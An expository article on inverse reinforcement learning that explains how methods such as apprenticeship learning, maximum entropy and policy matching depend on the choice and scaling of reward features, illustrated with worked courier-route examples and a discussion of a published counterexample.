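# Feature scaling and misspecified feature sets in inverse reinforcement learning

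## How inverse reinforcement learning uses reward features

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function gives each situation, or each action in a situation, a number that measures how desirable it is to the person or machine being observed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem matters because people often find a task easier to perform than to score. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of highway driving. A driver trades off speed, lane, following distance and distance from the kerb. Both researchers could drive competently, but they doubted that they could write down the exact weights for these factors.

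Applications range widely in size. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a helicopter that learned aerobatic manoeuvres from a pilot's preferences over 24 quantities. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters. Many methods, including the classic ones, build the reward from features, which are numbers computed from a state or from a state and an action. Someone picks these features in advance, and that choice determines which rewards the method can find.

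### The decision process and the inverse problem

The setting is usually a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

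In the inverse problem, the learner has all of this except the reward. Instead, it has demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions from an "expert". The field uses this word for whoever supplied the behaviour, whether or not they are skilled. The task is to find a reward that explains the demonstrations.

Inferring a reward from an expert's behavior requires an assumption about how reward leads to action. One can assume that the expert acts optimally. A common alternative is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the expert picks the better action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1.

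### Linear rewards and feature expectations

With features φ₁ to φₖ and reward weights θ₁ to θₖ, the linear reward is

R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s) = θ·φ(s).

Features reduce the number of unknowns the learner has to find. One of Abbeel and Ng's test problems was a grid of 128 by 128 cells. They divided it into 64 blocks and gave each block one feature, so the learner had to find 64 weights instead of 16,384 rewards, one for each cell. Features also let the learner apply what it has learned to places the expert never visited. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, illustrate this with a robot that must cross a city quickly. If the robot has learned to prefer high speed limits and few stop signs, it can choose a road at an unfamiliar junction, where a robot that copies turns would have no basis for choosing.

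The span of the features is the set of all rewards that some choice of weights can express. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the span contains every possible reward, but no two pairs share a weight, so the learned reward does not generalise from one pair to another.

Linearity has a consequence on which much of the field rests. Put θ·φ into the definition of a policy's value, and the weights come out of the expectation:

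V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ θ·φ(sₜ)] = θ·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = θ·μ(π).

The vector μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted sums of each feature under π. It depends on the policy and the environment but not on the weights. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under every reward in the span of the features, including the expert's unknown one.

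### Four families of methods

Abbeel and Ng built their algorithm on this fact. It estimates the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the demonstrations, then starts from an arbitrary policy. Each round finds the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, then adds the optimal policy for those weights to the set. The algorithm stops when the margin falls below a tolerance ε, at which point some mixture of the policies has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. The difference in value between two policies is at most the length of the weight vector θ times the distance between their feature expectations. The mixture therefore loses at most ε under the true reward, provided that this reward lies in the span of the features and its weights have length at most 1. A later variant, maximum margin planning,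 requires a wider margin over policies that differ more from the expert's, and it penalizes violations instead of forbidding them. Gammelli and colleagues point out that if violations are forbidden, an imperfect expert can drive the solution to θ = 0.

The maximum entropy method, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes that the probability of behaviour rises exponentially with its reward. When actions have deterministic outcomes, a trajectory with summed features f has probability proportional to exp(θ·f). The method fits the reward weights θ by maximum likelihood. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the expert's feature expectations minus the model's, so the two are equal at the best fit, which makes this another form of feature matching. Many policies may match the expert's feature expectations, and the method selects the most random of them to avoid adding structure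 that the data do not require. Rawat and Rust show that the method's later form for uncertain outcomes is nearly identical to the logit models that economists have used since the 1980s to estimate preferences from sequences of choices.

Policy matching, as used by Neu and Szepesvári (2012) in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, minimises the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities, weighted by how often the expert visits each state. Supervised imitation can use the same loss, but here the adjustable parameters are reward weights. Each candidate θ defines a reward. The algorithm solves the decision process for that reward, turns the solution into a Boltzmann policy, and moves θ in the direction that reduces the loss. The learner can then act sensibly in states that the expert avoided.

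In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a probability distribution over rewards. It combines a prior over rewards with the likelihood of the demonstrations under the Boltzmann model to produce a posterior. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) mentions uniform, Gaussian and Beta priors as options. The posterior rarely has a closed form, so the standard algorithm draws samples from it, and each proposed sample requires solving the decision process again. According to *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), this computation is why users have mostly kept to small problems, often with a few hand-made features.

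### The expert's reward and a policy as good as the expert's

Someone using one of these methods may want a policy that performs as well as the expert, or may want the expert's reward itself, either to use in a new setting or to describe what the expert cares about. Abbeel and Ng promise only the policy, and their driving experiment shows how far the learned reward can be from the expert's even when the policy matches the expert's performance.

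In one demonstration, a researcher drove for two minutes in the middle lane of a simulated highway and ignored all other cars. The learned policy imitated this well. It also stayed in the middle lane all the time, and its collision feature was 0.054 against the demonstrator's 0.060. The learned weights were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane, −0.51 for the right lane and 0.009 for collisions. These weights are partly an accident of the fitting rather than a record of the driver's preferences. The demonstrator never entered either outer lane, so the recording holds no direct evidence that the right lane was nearly twice as bad as the left. The collision weight is slightly positive, although the demonstrator did not want collisions.

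This does no harm for some purposes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a unique reward is often unnecessary, because all the plausible rewards may lead to the same outcome in the intended application. Other purposes do need the reward. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of travel behaviour, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a reward that reproduces the routes people take today may not predict what they will do after a new toll or a road closure.

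An error in the feature set can make the learned reward wrong even when the learned policy is right. Suppose an expert driver cares about paving, but the learner has a feature for speed and none for paving. If the well-paved streets are also the fast ones, the learner will put all the weight on speed and still choose the expert's streets. The error will become visible only when a fast street develops potholes and the learner continues to choose it.

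The choice of goal also affects how to score a method. Arora and Doshi advise against comparing the values of the learned and true rewards directly, since different rewards can produce identical behaviour. Counting the states in which the resulting policies disagree is also unreliable, because one wrong action at a critical point may ruin the task. They recommend comparing the values of the two policies under the true reward, which is possible only in experiments where the tester knows that reward.

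### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even with perfect features, more than one reward can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. Behaviour that is optimal for one reward is also optimal for any positive multiple of it. The Boltzmann model determines the scale of the reward only when β is known, since doubling θ and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged.

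A larger freedom comes from potential shaping. Take any function h of the state and define

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next state. The added terms cancel along a trajectory except for the value at the start, which no action can change, so R and R′ lead to the same policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the corresponding theorem for Boltzmann-type experts: with the environment and discount factor known, behaviour identifies the reward up to such a potential and no further. Rawat and Rust add an extreme case. Set the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of the probability with which the expert takes it, and the resulting model reproduces the behaviour perfectly. It may still fail elsewhere, because rewards that differ by a potential can produce different behaviour once the transition probabilities change.

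A short list of features rules out most shaped rewards, since few of them lie in the features' span. This is a benefit of linear rewards, but it makes the inferred reward depend on who chose the features. Some ambiguity usually remains. If two features rise and fall together across all the options the expert faced, weight can move from one to the other without changing the predicted behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, account for this in their measure of error for linear rewards under the maximum entropy model. They scale errors in the feature weights θ by the curvature of the fitting loss, so an error along a flat direction, where the loss does not change, counts as zero. Their guarantee that the error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations therefore covers only the other directions, and more data of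 the same kind cannot reduce errors along the flat ones.

### A courier with two routes

A small numerical example shows such a flat direction. A courier travels daily from a depot to a customer by either route A or route B. Each route is described by two features, speed (φ₁) and smoothness (φ₂), and A scores one unit higher than B on both. The courier takes A on 80% of days.

Assume that the choice is logistic in the difference in reward, with β = 1. This is the form that Tran and colleagues give for standard route-choice models, where the attributes are such things as travel time, cost and number of turns. Then

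P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ + θ₂))),

and a probability of 0.8 requires θ₁ + θ₂ = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.386. The data determine the sum and leave the split open. The courier's policy contains one free number, the probability of A, and the reward has two weights.

The split starts to matter when the courier chooses between two other routes, C and D. If C is one unit faster and one unit rougher than D, the difference in reward is θ₁ − θ₂.

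| Weight on speed, θ₁ | Weight on smoothness, θ₂ | Chance of A over B | Chance of C over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.693 | 0.693 | 80% | 50% |
| 1.386 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0 | 1.386 | 80% | 20% |
| 2.386 | −1 | 80% | 97% |

All four rows fit the observed trips equally well, and observing more choices between A and B would not distinguish them. A method that returns a single answer must use something other than the trips to choose the split, such as a prior or a preference for short weight vectors. Preferring short vectors gives the even split in the top row, but only when the features are in these units.

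The margin method gives a different result for the same trips. If B is scored as (0, 0) and A as (1, 1), the courier's feature expectations are (0.8, 0.8). Starting from the policy "always B", the first round finds equal positive weights and adds the policy "always A". In the second round, any weights with a positive sum make "always A" better than the courier, and any with a negative sum make "always B" better. The largest margin is therefore zero, at θ₁ + θ₂ = 0, and the algorithm stops. A mixture that follows "always A" with probability 0.8 and "always B" with probability 0.2 matches the courier exactly, but the final weights give the two routes equal reward. This is because the method has no noise model to explain the courier's use of both routes, and an optimal traveller who divides trips between two routes must be indifferent between them.

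### Ways in which features can be wrong

So far the courier's two features have been exactly the quantities that the reward depends on. In practice they may not be. The worst case is a misspecified feature set, whose span does not contain the true reward. A feature has the wrong scale when its units make it larger or smaller than the fitting method assumes, as when smoothness runs from 0 to 10 and speed from 0 to 1. Features are mixed when each combines several relevant quantities, such as "speed plus smoothness" and "speed minus smoothness". A perturbed feature contains noise, like a smoothness score from a badly mounted sensor, which may leave the true reward outside the span. A missing feature is a quantity that the true reward depends on but the learner lacks, such as steepness when the courier dislikes a hill for being steep. An irrelevant feature, or distractor, is one that the learner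 has but that does not affect the true reward, such as the number of letters in the street's name.

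## Finding out which changes to the features a method ignores

Scaling features wrongly or mixing them does not change their span. Some methods learn the same reward whatever units the features are in, while others learn a different one because at some step they use the length of the weight vector or the feature expectation vector.

### Why a linear transformation leaves the reward unchanged

Replace the feature vector φ with φ′ = Aφ, where A is an invertible matrix. For any weights θ on the old features, let θ′ = A⁻ᵀθ, the inverse transpose of A times θ. Then

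θ′·φ′ = (A⁻ᵀθ)ᵀAφ = θᵀA⁻¹Aφ = θ·φ.

Because A is invertible, the old and new features can express exactly the same rewards. If A only multiplies each feature i by λᵢ, dividing weight i by λᵢ keeps the reward the same.

The courier's reward has weights of 0.693 on speed and 0.693 on smoothness. If the smoothness scale runs to 10 instead of 1, the same reward has weights of 0.693 and 0.0693. If the original features are replaced by their sum and difference, the weights are 0.693 and 0. All three pairs describe the same courier, though a reader of the second pair might think smoothness hardly matters. To compare two runs with different features, a researcher can convert one set of weights back with θ = Aᵀθ′ or compare the rewards of particular routes.

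If a method chooses weights by minimising a score that depends on them only through the reward θ·φ or the policy that follows from it, then θ′ has the same score after the transformation as θ had before. The best weights in one version therefore correspond to the best weights in the other and give the same reward. This holds for a likelihood, a squared difference in action probabilities or any other score that meets this condition.

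It does not cover every change to the features. A matrix with no inverse loses information. For example, a learner that keeps only "speed plus smoothness" can no longer tell route C from route D, since C is one unit faster and one unit rougher. Replacing speed with its logarithm also changes the span. Adding a constant b to feature i adds θᵢb to the reward at every step. In a discounted process that never ends, this changes the value of every policy by the same θᵢb/(1 − γ), so the preferred behaviour stays the same. If trips can vary in length, the constant raises or lowers the courier's total reward for each extra street, which may change the best route.

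Rescaling the features also differs from rescaling the reward. Multiplying every feature by 10 and dividing every weight by 10 leaves the reward unchanged, whereas multiplying the reward by 10 makes a Boltzmann expert favour higher-value actions more strongly. A method can therefore depend on the size of the reward, as the Boltzmann model does, without depending on the units of the features. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the predictions of a continuous model of behaviour never depend on the size of the reward, the model must predict the same policy for all rewards. This is because any reward can be shrunk gradually to zero, and if the prediction stays the same along the way, it must equal the prediction for a reward of zero.

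### Exact and approximate feature matching

Feature expectations change as features do, so μ′(π) = Aμ(π). If a policy matches the expert exactly in the old features, it also does in the new ones, and vice versa. With smoothness on the longer scale, route A scores (1, 10), route B scores (0, 0), and the courier's feature expectations are (0.8, 8), so a policy that takes route A 80% of the time still matches them. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, point out that a learner able to match feature expectations does nearly as well as the expert under every linear reward. When the match is exact, this holds however large the weights are.

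In practice the match is approximate, because demonstrations are limited in number and length, and because the algorithm of Abbeel and Ng stops once the mismatch d = μ(π) − μ_E has Euclidean length at most ε. In the new features, d becomes Ad, and its squared length becomes dᵀAᵀAd. The length stays the same for every d only when AᵀA is the identity matrix, which means that A is a rotation or a reflection. Multiplying all the features by one factor does little harm, because ε can be multiplied by the same factor. But no change to ε can compensate for changing the units of only one feature.

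Length also affects which policies the algorithm tries. Its margin version searches over weight vectors of length at most 1. A simpler projection version takes a line through the feature expectations of earlier policies, finds the point on it nearest to the expert's feature expectations, and uses the vector from that point to the expert's as the weights. In the first round of both versions, the weights point from the starting policy's feature expectations towards the expert's. In the new features this direction is A(μ_E − μ₀), equivalent to weights AᵀA(μ_E − μ₀) on the old features. Multiplying a feature by λ therefore multiplies the equivalent weight on the old feature by λ².

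With the original features, the courier's first round, starting from "always B", gives speed and smoothness equal weight, so routes C and D score the same. Multiplying smoothness by 10 makes the ratio of the speed weight to the smoothness weight 1 to 10 on the new features, or 1 to 100 in the original units, so D scores much higher than C. A scores higher than B in both cases, and the demonstrations contain no other choice, so they would not reveal the difference. The difference can still reach the user, because the algorithm returns the policies from all its rounds, and in their driving experiments Abbeel and Ng chose one by inspection.

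*Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) keeps these conventions, searching over weights of length at most 1 and measuring the accuracy of its estimated feature expectations by Euclidean distance. Gammelli and colleagues also state the guarantee in terms of Euclidean distance and ε. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) instead confines every feature and every weight to the range from −1 to 1. It aims to reproduce the whole distribution of the expert's total reward, not just its average. A policy that reproduces the distribution of the expert's accumulated features achieves this for any weights. Because the class of policies needed may be too large, the paper proposes discretising the features, which reintroduces an approximation error. The effect of a given error in one feature then depends on that feature's weight.

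### Neu and Szepesvári's counterexample

In their 2007 paper on policy matching, Neu and Szepesvári argued that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee rests on a "hidden assumption" that the scales of the features are known. Their example has two features, each with a true weight of √2/2, so the weight vector has length 1. The expert's feature expectations are (0, φ_E,2), and the learner's are (−ε, φ_E,2). The paper prints the learner's second entry as 0, but its next line and the distance of ε between the two policies both require φ_E,2.

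Now let the true reward place those same weights on rescaled features, λ₁φ₁ and λ₂φ₂, while the learner goes on measuring distance in φ₁ and φ₂. The expert's value is 0.707·λ₂φ_E,2, and the learner's is 0.707·(λ₂φ_E,2 − λ₁ε). Dividing the second by the first gives the learner's relative performance:

1 − (λ₁/λ₂)·ε/φ_E,2.

This falls without limit as λ₁/λ₂ grows, but the learner's measure of the distance between the two policies stays the same. The values below use ε = 0.01, φ_E,2 = 1 and λ₂ = 1.

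| λ₁/λ₂ | Expert's value | Learner's value | Learner's value divided by expert's | Length of weights times ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.700 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.707 | 0.636 | 0.90 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 0.707 | 0 | 0 | 0.707 |
| 1,000 | 0.707 | −6.364 | −9 | 7.071 |

Abbeel and Ng could point to the last column, where their bound on the loss, the length of the true weight vector times ε, holds in every row. In the learner's units, the true weights in the bottom row are 707 and 0.707, so the vector's length is about 707. The bound therefore permits a loss of about 7, and the learner loses almost exactly that much. Their theorem guarantees a loss of at most ε only for weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. They state this condition explicitly and use it to keep all rewards between −1 and 1.

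With this reply the theorem still holds, but it is of little use to someone who does not know the true weights and so cannot check their length. Shrinking the reward until the condition holds does not help either. Dividing the bottom row's weights by 708 makes them small enough, and the learner then loses no more than 0.01, as promised. But the expert's value also shrinks, to 0.001, so the permitted loss is ten times the expert's value and the relative performance is still −9. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) points out that, for any fixed ε, multiplying the reward by a small enough constant brings every policy within ε of optimal. In inverse reinforcement learning the scale of the true reward is unknown, so we cannot call a value of ε small without comparing it with the values that policies can achieve under that reward.

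Choosing what to compare the loss with is a matter of judgement, and the ratio that Neu and Szepesvári use has a weakness. Adding a constant to the reward so that every policy's value rises by 100 makes no policy better or worse than another, but it changes the ratio in the bottom row from −9 to 0.93. The gap between good and bad policies is a more reliable comparison because the constant doesn't change it, and it can make the loss look small. If some available policy had a first feature expectation of −1, its value would be about 707 below the expert's, and a loss of 7 would be 1% of that gap. If all the realistic alternatives had values within one unit of the expert's, the same loss would be severe.

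The counterexample has two further limits. It gives a policy that would pass the stopping test, but doesn't show that the algorithm would ever return such a policy. It also uses a negative feature expectation, whereas Abbeel and Ng require features between 0 and 1. The second problem can be fixed without changing the arithmetic if the first feature records collisions, with a weight of −0.707, and its expectation is 0 for the expert and 0.01 for the learner.

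Abbeel and Ng's driving results suggest how this could matter. In the "nice" driving style, which puts avoiding collisions first, the demonstrator's collision feature was 0.0000 and the learned policy's was 0.0001. Their left-lane features were 0.1325 and 0.0904. The lane mismatch is about 420 times as large, so it counts for far more in the Euclidean distance. But if a collision were 1,000 times as bad as an equal amount of time in the left lane, the collision mismatch would be more than twice as bad as the lane mismatch. The difference of 0.0001 may be only rounding or sampling error, but a distance in these units is a poor way to tell whether it matters.

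A smaller ε would remove the problem in principle. To reduce the loss in the bottom row to 0.01, ε must shrink by a factor of 707. The number of demonstrations that Abbeel and Ng prove sufficient grows as 1/ε², so it rises by a factor of 500,000. This is a worst-case figure, and their experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. Still, the number needed for the guarantee becomes very large when a feature matters much more than one would expect from its units.

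Arora and Doshi cite the paper as proof that the accuracy of inverse reinforcement learning is closely tied to the scaling of correct features. The counterexample establishes less than that, because it concerns a guarantee for approximate feature matching. Methods that fit the reward in other ways need to be examined separately.

### Where the other methods measure length

Neu and Szepesvári (2008), in *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote five methods in a common notation, each minimising a measure of dissimilarity between the behaviour a reward produces and the demonstrations. They concluded that all five are sensitive to the scale of the features except policy matching and the maximum entropy method, which compare probability distributions. They worried less about scale in their own application, where each feature was 1 or 0 according to whether a step in parsing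 a sentence used a particular grammar rule. Binary features provide a natural convention, but they do not settle the question in general, because a collision and a moment in the left lane can both score 1 without mattering equally.

#### Multiplicative weights

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the problem as a game. The learner chooses a policy, and an opponent chooses non-negative weights that sum to 1. The learner seeks the largest advantage over the expert under the least favourable weights:

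max over π of min over θ of θ·(μ(π) − μ_E).

The features must lie between −1 and 1, and higher values must be better. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner's advantage is smallest. The learner therefore looks for the policy whose smallest advantage on any feature is largest, which requires comparing advantages measured in different units.

Suppose policy P beats the expert by 4 units of speed and 1 of smoothness, and policy Q beats the expert by 2 units of each. The smallest advantage is 1 for P and 2 for Q, so the learner chooses Q. Dividing the speed feature by 10 changes the advantages to 0.4 and 1 for P, and 0.2 and 2 for Q, so the learner chooses P. The learner solves both games exactly, so a smaller ε would not prevent this switch. Rescaling the features by positive factors does preserve one part of the guarantee. Both policies beat the expert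 on both features, so they remain better under any non-negative weights.

Mixing the features can destroy that part too. A courier who cares only about smoothness has weights of 0.5 on "speed plus smoothness" and −0.5 on "speed minus smoothness", and the method does not allow negative weights. Syed and Schapire recommend including a negated copy of each feature whose sign is uncertain. If every feature has a negated copy, the opponent can penalize a mismatch in either direction, and the learner's best policy matches the expert exactly. Units then no longer affect the exact solution, but they still affect approximate solutions, where the error is the largest mismatch on any one feature instead of the Euclidean length.

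The method can also run without an expert, by setting μ_E to zero, and then even the zero points of the features affect the answer. In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, the collision feature was 0 during contact with another car and ½ otherwise, the off-road feature was 0 off the road and ½ on it, and the three speeds scored ½, ¾ and 1. With no demonstrations, the algorithm learned to drive as fast as possible without risking a collision or leaving the road. The scoring helps to explain this caution, because speed never scored below the other two features, so the worst-case weights did not need to include it. If the three speeds had scored 0, ¼ and ½, speed would have been the lowest feature when driving safely at medium speed. The best policy against the worst-case weights would then have included some driving at top speed, despite causing some collisions.

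#### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff and colleagues minimise a sum of two parts. The first is the amount by which the best competing policy beats the demonstration after receiving a bonus for differing from it. The bonus might be the number of places the competing route visits that the demonstrated route does not. This part depends on the weights only through the reward, so it is the same whatever units the features are in.

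The second part is a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weight vector, so it depends on the features' units. A feature recorded in large numbers needs only a small weight to have a given effect on the reward, so the penalty on using it is small. For the same effect, the penalty on smoothness is a hundredth as large on a scale to 10 as on a scale to 1, and the fitted reward shifts towards smoothness. A Bayesian prior over the weights can have the same effect. The length of the weights also appears in the guarantee for learning from a series of n planning problems. If some weight vector θ* satisfies all the margin requirements, and the feature vector has length at most 1 in every state, the total loss is at most ‖θ*‖·√(n(1 + ln n)). As with Abbeel and Ng's bound, the user does not know the constant, here ‖θ*‖, in advance.

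Duplicating a feature has the same effect here as changing its units. If smoothness appears twice in the list, each copy can have half the weight, which halves the penalty on smoothness, just as multiplying it by √2 would. Euclidean distances between feature expectations change in the same way, because the duplicated mismatch counts twice in the sum of squares.

#### Maximum entropy and policy matching

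In the maximum entropy method, the weights affect the probability of a trajectory only through its reward. Without a penalty, changing the features' units therefore changes neither the likelihood nor the set of rewards that maximise it. At a finite maximum the feature expectations match exactly, so the distance that ε measures is zero. The estimates can still be wrong. If the demonstrations misstate the expert's collision rate by 0.01, the model will reproduce that error whatever the units, and the error will do as much harm as it would under any other method.

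An implementation can lose this invariance by stopping early. If it stops when the gradient is short, it applies the same Euclidean test as Abbeel and Ng, because the gradient is the remaining gap in feature expectations. Scaling can also matter when different pairs of weights reproduce the courier's observed trips perfectly, because the pair returned then depends on the optimiser. Gradient ascent from zero weights moves only in the direction of the feature difference between A and B. In the original units that direction is (1, 1), and the search ends at equal weights, which give a 50% chance of choosing C over D. With smoothness multiplied by 10, the direction is (1, 10), and the search ends at weights of 0.014 and 0.137. In the original units these are 0.014 and 1.372, and the chance of choosing C falls to 20%.

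Extensions of the method can also make it depend on length. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Audiffren, Valko and colleagues, 2015) adds trajectories from people of unknown skill to the expert's demonstrations and penalises weights that give similar trajectories very different rewards. The difference in reward does not depend on the features' units, but the paper's general-purpose measure of similarity does. The measure is exp(−‖f − f′‖²/2σ), where f and f′ are the summed features of two trajectories and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with Euclidean distance, so a change of units alters which trajectories count as similar. The algorithm also shrinks the whole weight vector whenever its largest entry exceeds a fixed limit, and the weight on a feature recorded in small numbers reaches that limit sooner.

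The best fit that policy matching can achieve is also the same for any invertible A. Ordinary gradient steps still follow a different path when the features' units change. Natural gradients, which correct each step based on how the policy responds to the weights, are designed to prevent this.

A user can check a program without knowing its internals by running it twice from the same starting reward, the second time with one feature multiplied by 10. Multiplying that feature's new weight by 10 then returns it to the original units. If the two rewards still differ, either some step depends on scale, or the data don't determine some combination of the weights and the program chose a different value for it in each run. The user should also compare predictions for choices absent from the demonstrations. In the courier example, the predicted share of trips by A would be 80% in both runs, and only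 the predictions involving C and D would differ.

| Method | Changes to the features that have no effect | Step that depends on units |
|---|---|---|
| Exact feature matching | Any invertible A | None |
| Margin and projection algorithms | Rotations and reflections; one common factor, if ε changes with it | Weights of length at most 1; Euclidean distance to the expert; ε above zero |
| Multiplicative weights, signs known | Reordering; one common factor, at the exact solution | Weights that sum to 1, so that the smallest advantage decides |
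| Maximum margin planning | Rotations and reflections | Penalty on the squared length of the weights |
| Maximum entropy, no penalty | Any invertible A, at the exact optimum | None at the optimum; early stopping, limits on the weights and the choice between ties can add one |
| Policy matching | Any invertible A, at the exact optimum | None at the optimum; ordinary gradient steps on the way there |

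## Setting the scale of each feature

The maximum entropy method finds the same reward whatever units the features are in when it fits the weights by likelihood alone, but this can work badly with few demonstrations. A feature's average over a small sample almost never equals its true expectation. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, warn that a maximum entropy model can overfit severely if it has to match such averages exactly. A common remedy is to penalize large weights, which amounts to putting a prior on them. The choice of units for each feature then becomes an assumption about how much that feature is likely to matter.

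Suppose the prior on every weight is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the user rescales smoothness so that it runs to 10 instead of 1, its weight has a standard deviation of 10 in the original units, while the speed weight still has a standard deviation of 1. The user has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that smoothness probably matters much more than speed.

### How a penalty relaxes feature matching

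Dudík and colleagues used sightings and environmental maps to predict where bird species live. Their model has the same form as the maximum entropy model of trajectories, but it assigns probabilities to places on a map. They show that maximising the average log-likelihood minus an L1 penalty, Σ εᵢ|θᵢ|, gives the most random distribution whose expectation for each feature i lies within εᵢ of the sample average.

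The gradient shows why. Without a penalty, the slope of the average log-likelihood with respect to θᵢ is the expert's feature expectation minus the model's. The penalty's slope is εᵢ when θᵢ is positive and −εᵢ when it is negative. At the best fit the two slopes balance, so

- μ_E,i − μᵢ(θ) = εᵢ if θᵢ > 0,
- μ_E,i − μᵢ(θ) = −εᵢ if θᵢ < 0,
- |μ_E,i − μᵢ(θ)| ≤ εᵢ if θᵢ = 0.

The error in each feature expectation can be at most εᵢ, measured in that feature's own units. If the penalty sets every εᵢ to 0.05, the method allows an error of 0.05 collisions just as it allows one of 0.05 kilometres per hour.

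The squared penalty (α/2)Σθᵢ², which corresponds to a Gaussian prior, has slope αθᵢ, so at the best fit the mismatch dᵢ = μ_E,i − μᵢ(θ) equals αθᵢ. The equivalent matching problem penalizes these mismatches by Σdᵢ²/(2α) instead of setting a fixed limit on each one. Like a Euclidean distance, this penalty adds up squared errors in different units.

A separate tolerance for each feature can remove the dependence on units. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) sets each tolerance εᵢ with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to lie from the true expectation. The tolerance is proportional to the feature's range and to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Multiplying a feature by 10 multiplies εᵢ by 10 and divides the matching weight θᵢ by 10, so the penalty εᵢ|θᵢ| stays the same. The paper's bound on the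 difference in expected reward between the learner and the expert is the sum of these penalties, Σεᵢ|θᵢ|, so it doesn't change either.

These tolerances can be very loose. With ten demonstrations, the number used in the racing and gridworld tests, the formula at 95% confidence allows an error of up to 39% of the possible range in each feature's discounted sum. A learner that spent a third of its time off the track could still count as matching an expert who never left it. *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification* (2020) makes the same connection for classifiers, deriving each L1 coefficient from the width of the interval estimate for that feature's expectation. Features with poorly estimated expectations then receive little or no weight.

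### The courier's trips in two sets of units

The courier takes route A over route B on 80% of days, which fixes the sum of the speed and smoothness weights at 1.386. As a squared penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero, it stops affecting this sum but still determines how the sum is divided between the two weights, because the solution approaches the shortest weight vector that fits the data. In the original units, that vector is (0.693, 0.693).

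With smoothness multiplied by 10, the shortest vector that fits is (0.014, 1.373) in the original units. Both fits predict the observed trips perfectly.

Suppose the courier then chooses between two new routes, E and F, where E is two units faster and one unit rougher. The difference in reward is 2θ₁ − θ₂. It is 0.693 in the first fit, which gives a 67% chance of choosing E, and −1.345 in the second, which gives a 21% chance, so the preferred route changes from E to F.

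| Smoothness multiplied by | Speed weight | Smoothness weight, in original units | Chance of A over B | Chance of E over F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.373 | 0.014 | 80% | 94% |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 80% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.277 | 1.109 | 80% | 36% |
| 10 | 0.014 | 1.373 | 80% | 21% |

For a general factor λ, the weights in the original units are 1.386/(1 + λ²) times (1, λ²). The preference between E and F reverses at λ = √2, or about 1.41, which is smaller than the factor for converting miles to kilometres.

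A penalty large enough to reduce overfitting also changes the prediction for the observed routes. With α = 0.1 and the average log-likelihood per trip, fitting in the original units gives each feature a weight of 0.539 and lowers the predicted share of A to 74.6%. The mismatch on each feature is αθᵢ = 0.054, as the formula requires. With smoothness multiplied by 10, the same penalty barely affects the fit, and the predicted share is 79.9%. A user could mistake this closer fit for evidence that the larger scale is better.

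An L1 penalty of 0.05 per feature responds more abruptly to rescaling. In the original units, it lets the share of A fall to 75% and doesn't determine how the weight is split between the two features, since every pair of non-negative weights with the same sum has the same penalty. When smoothness is multiplied by 10, an error of 0.05 in it is only 0.005 in the original units, so the share of A must be at least 79.5%. At that share, the error in speed is well within its tolerance, so the method puts all the weight on smoothness and exactly zero on speed. A reader who takes a zero weight to mean that a feature is irrelevant would wrongly discard speed.

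### The same choice without a penalty

Plain gradient ascent from zero weights ends at the same points as the vanishing squared penalty. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains why by induction. The weights start at zero, and each step adds a multiple of a feature vector from the data, so they remain a linear combination of those vectors. Among the weight vectors that fit the data exactly, only the shortest is such a combination.

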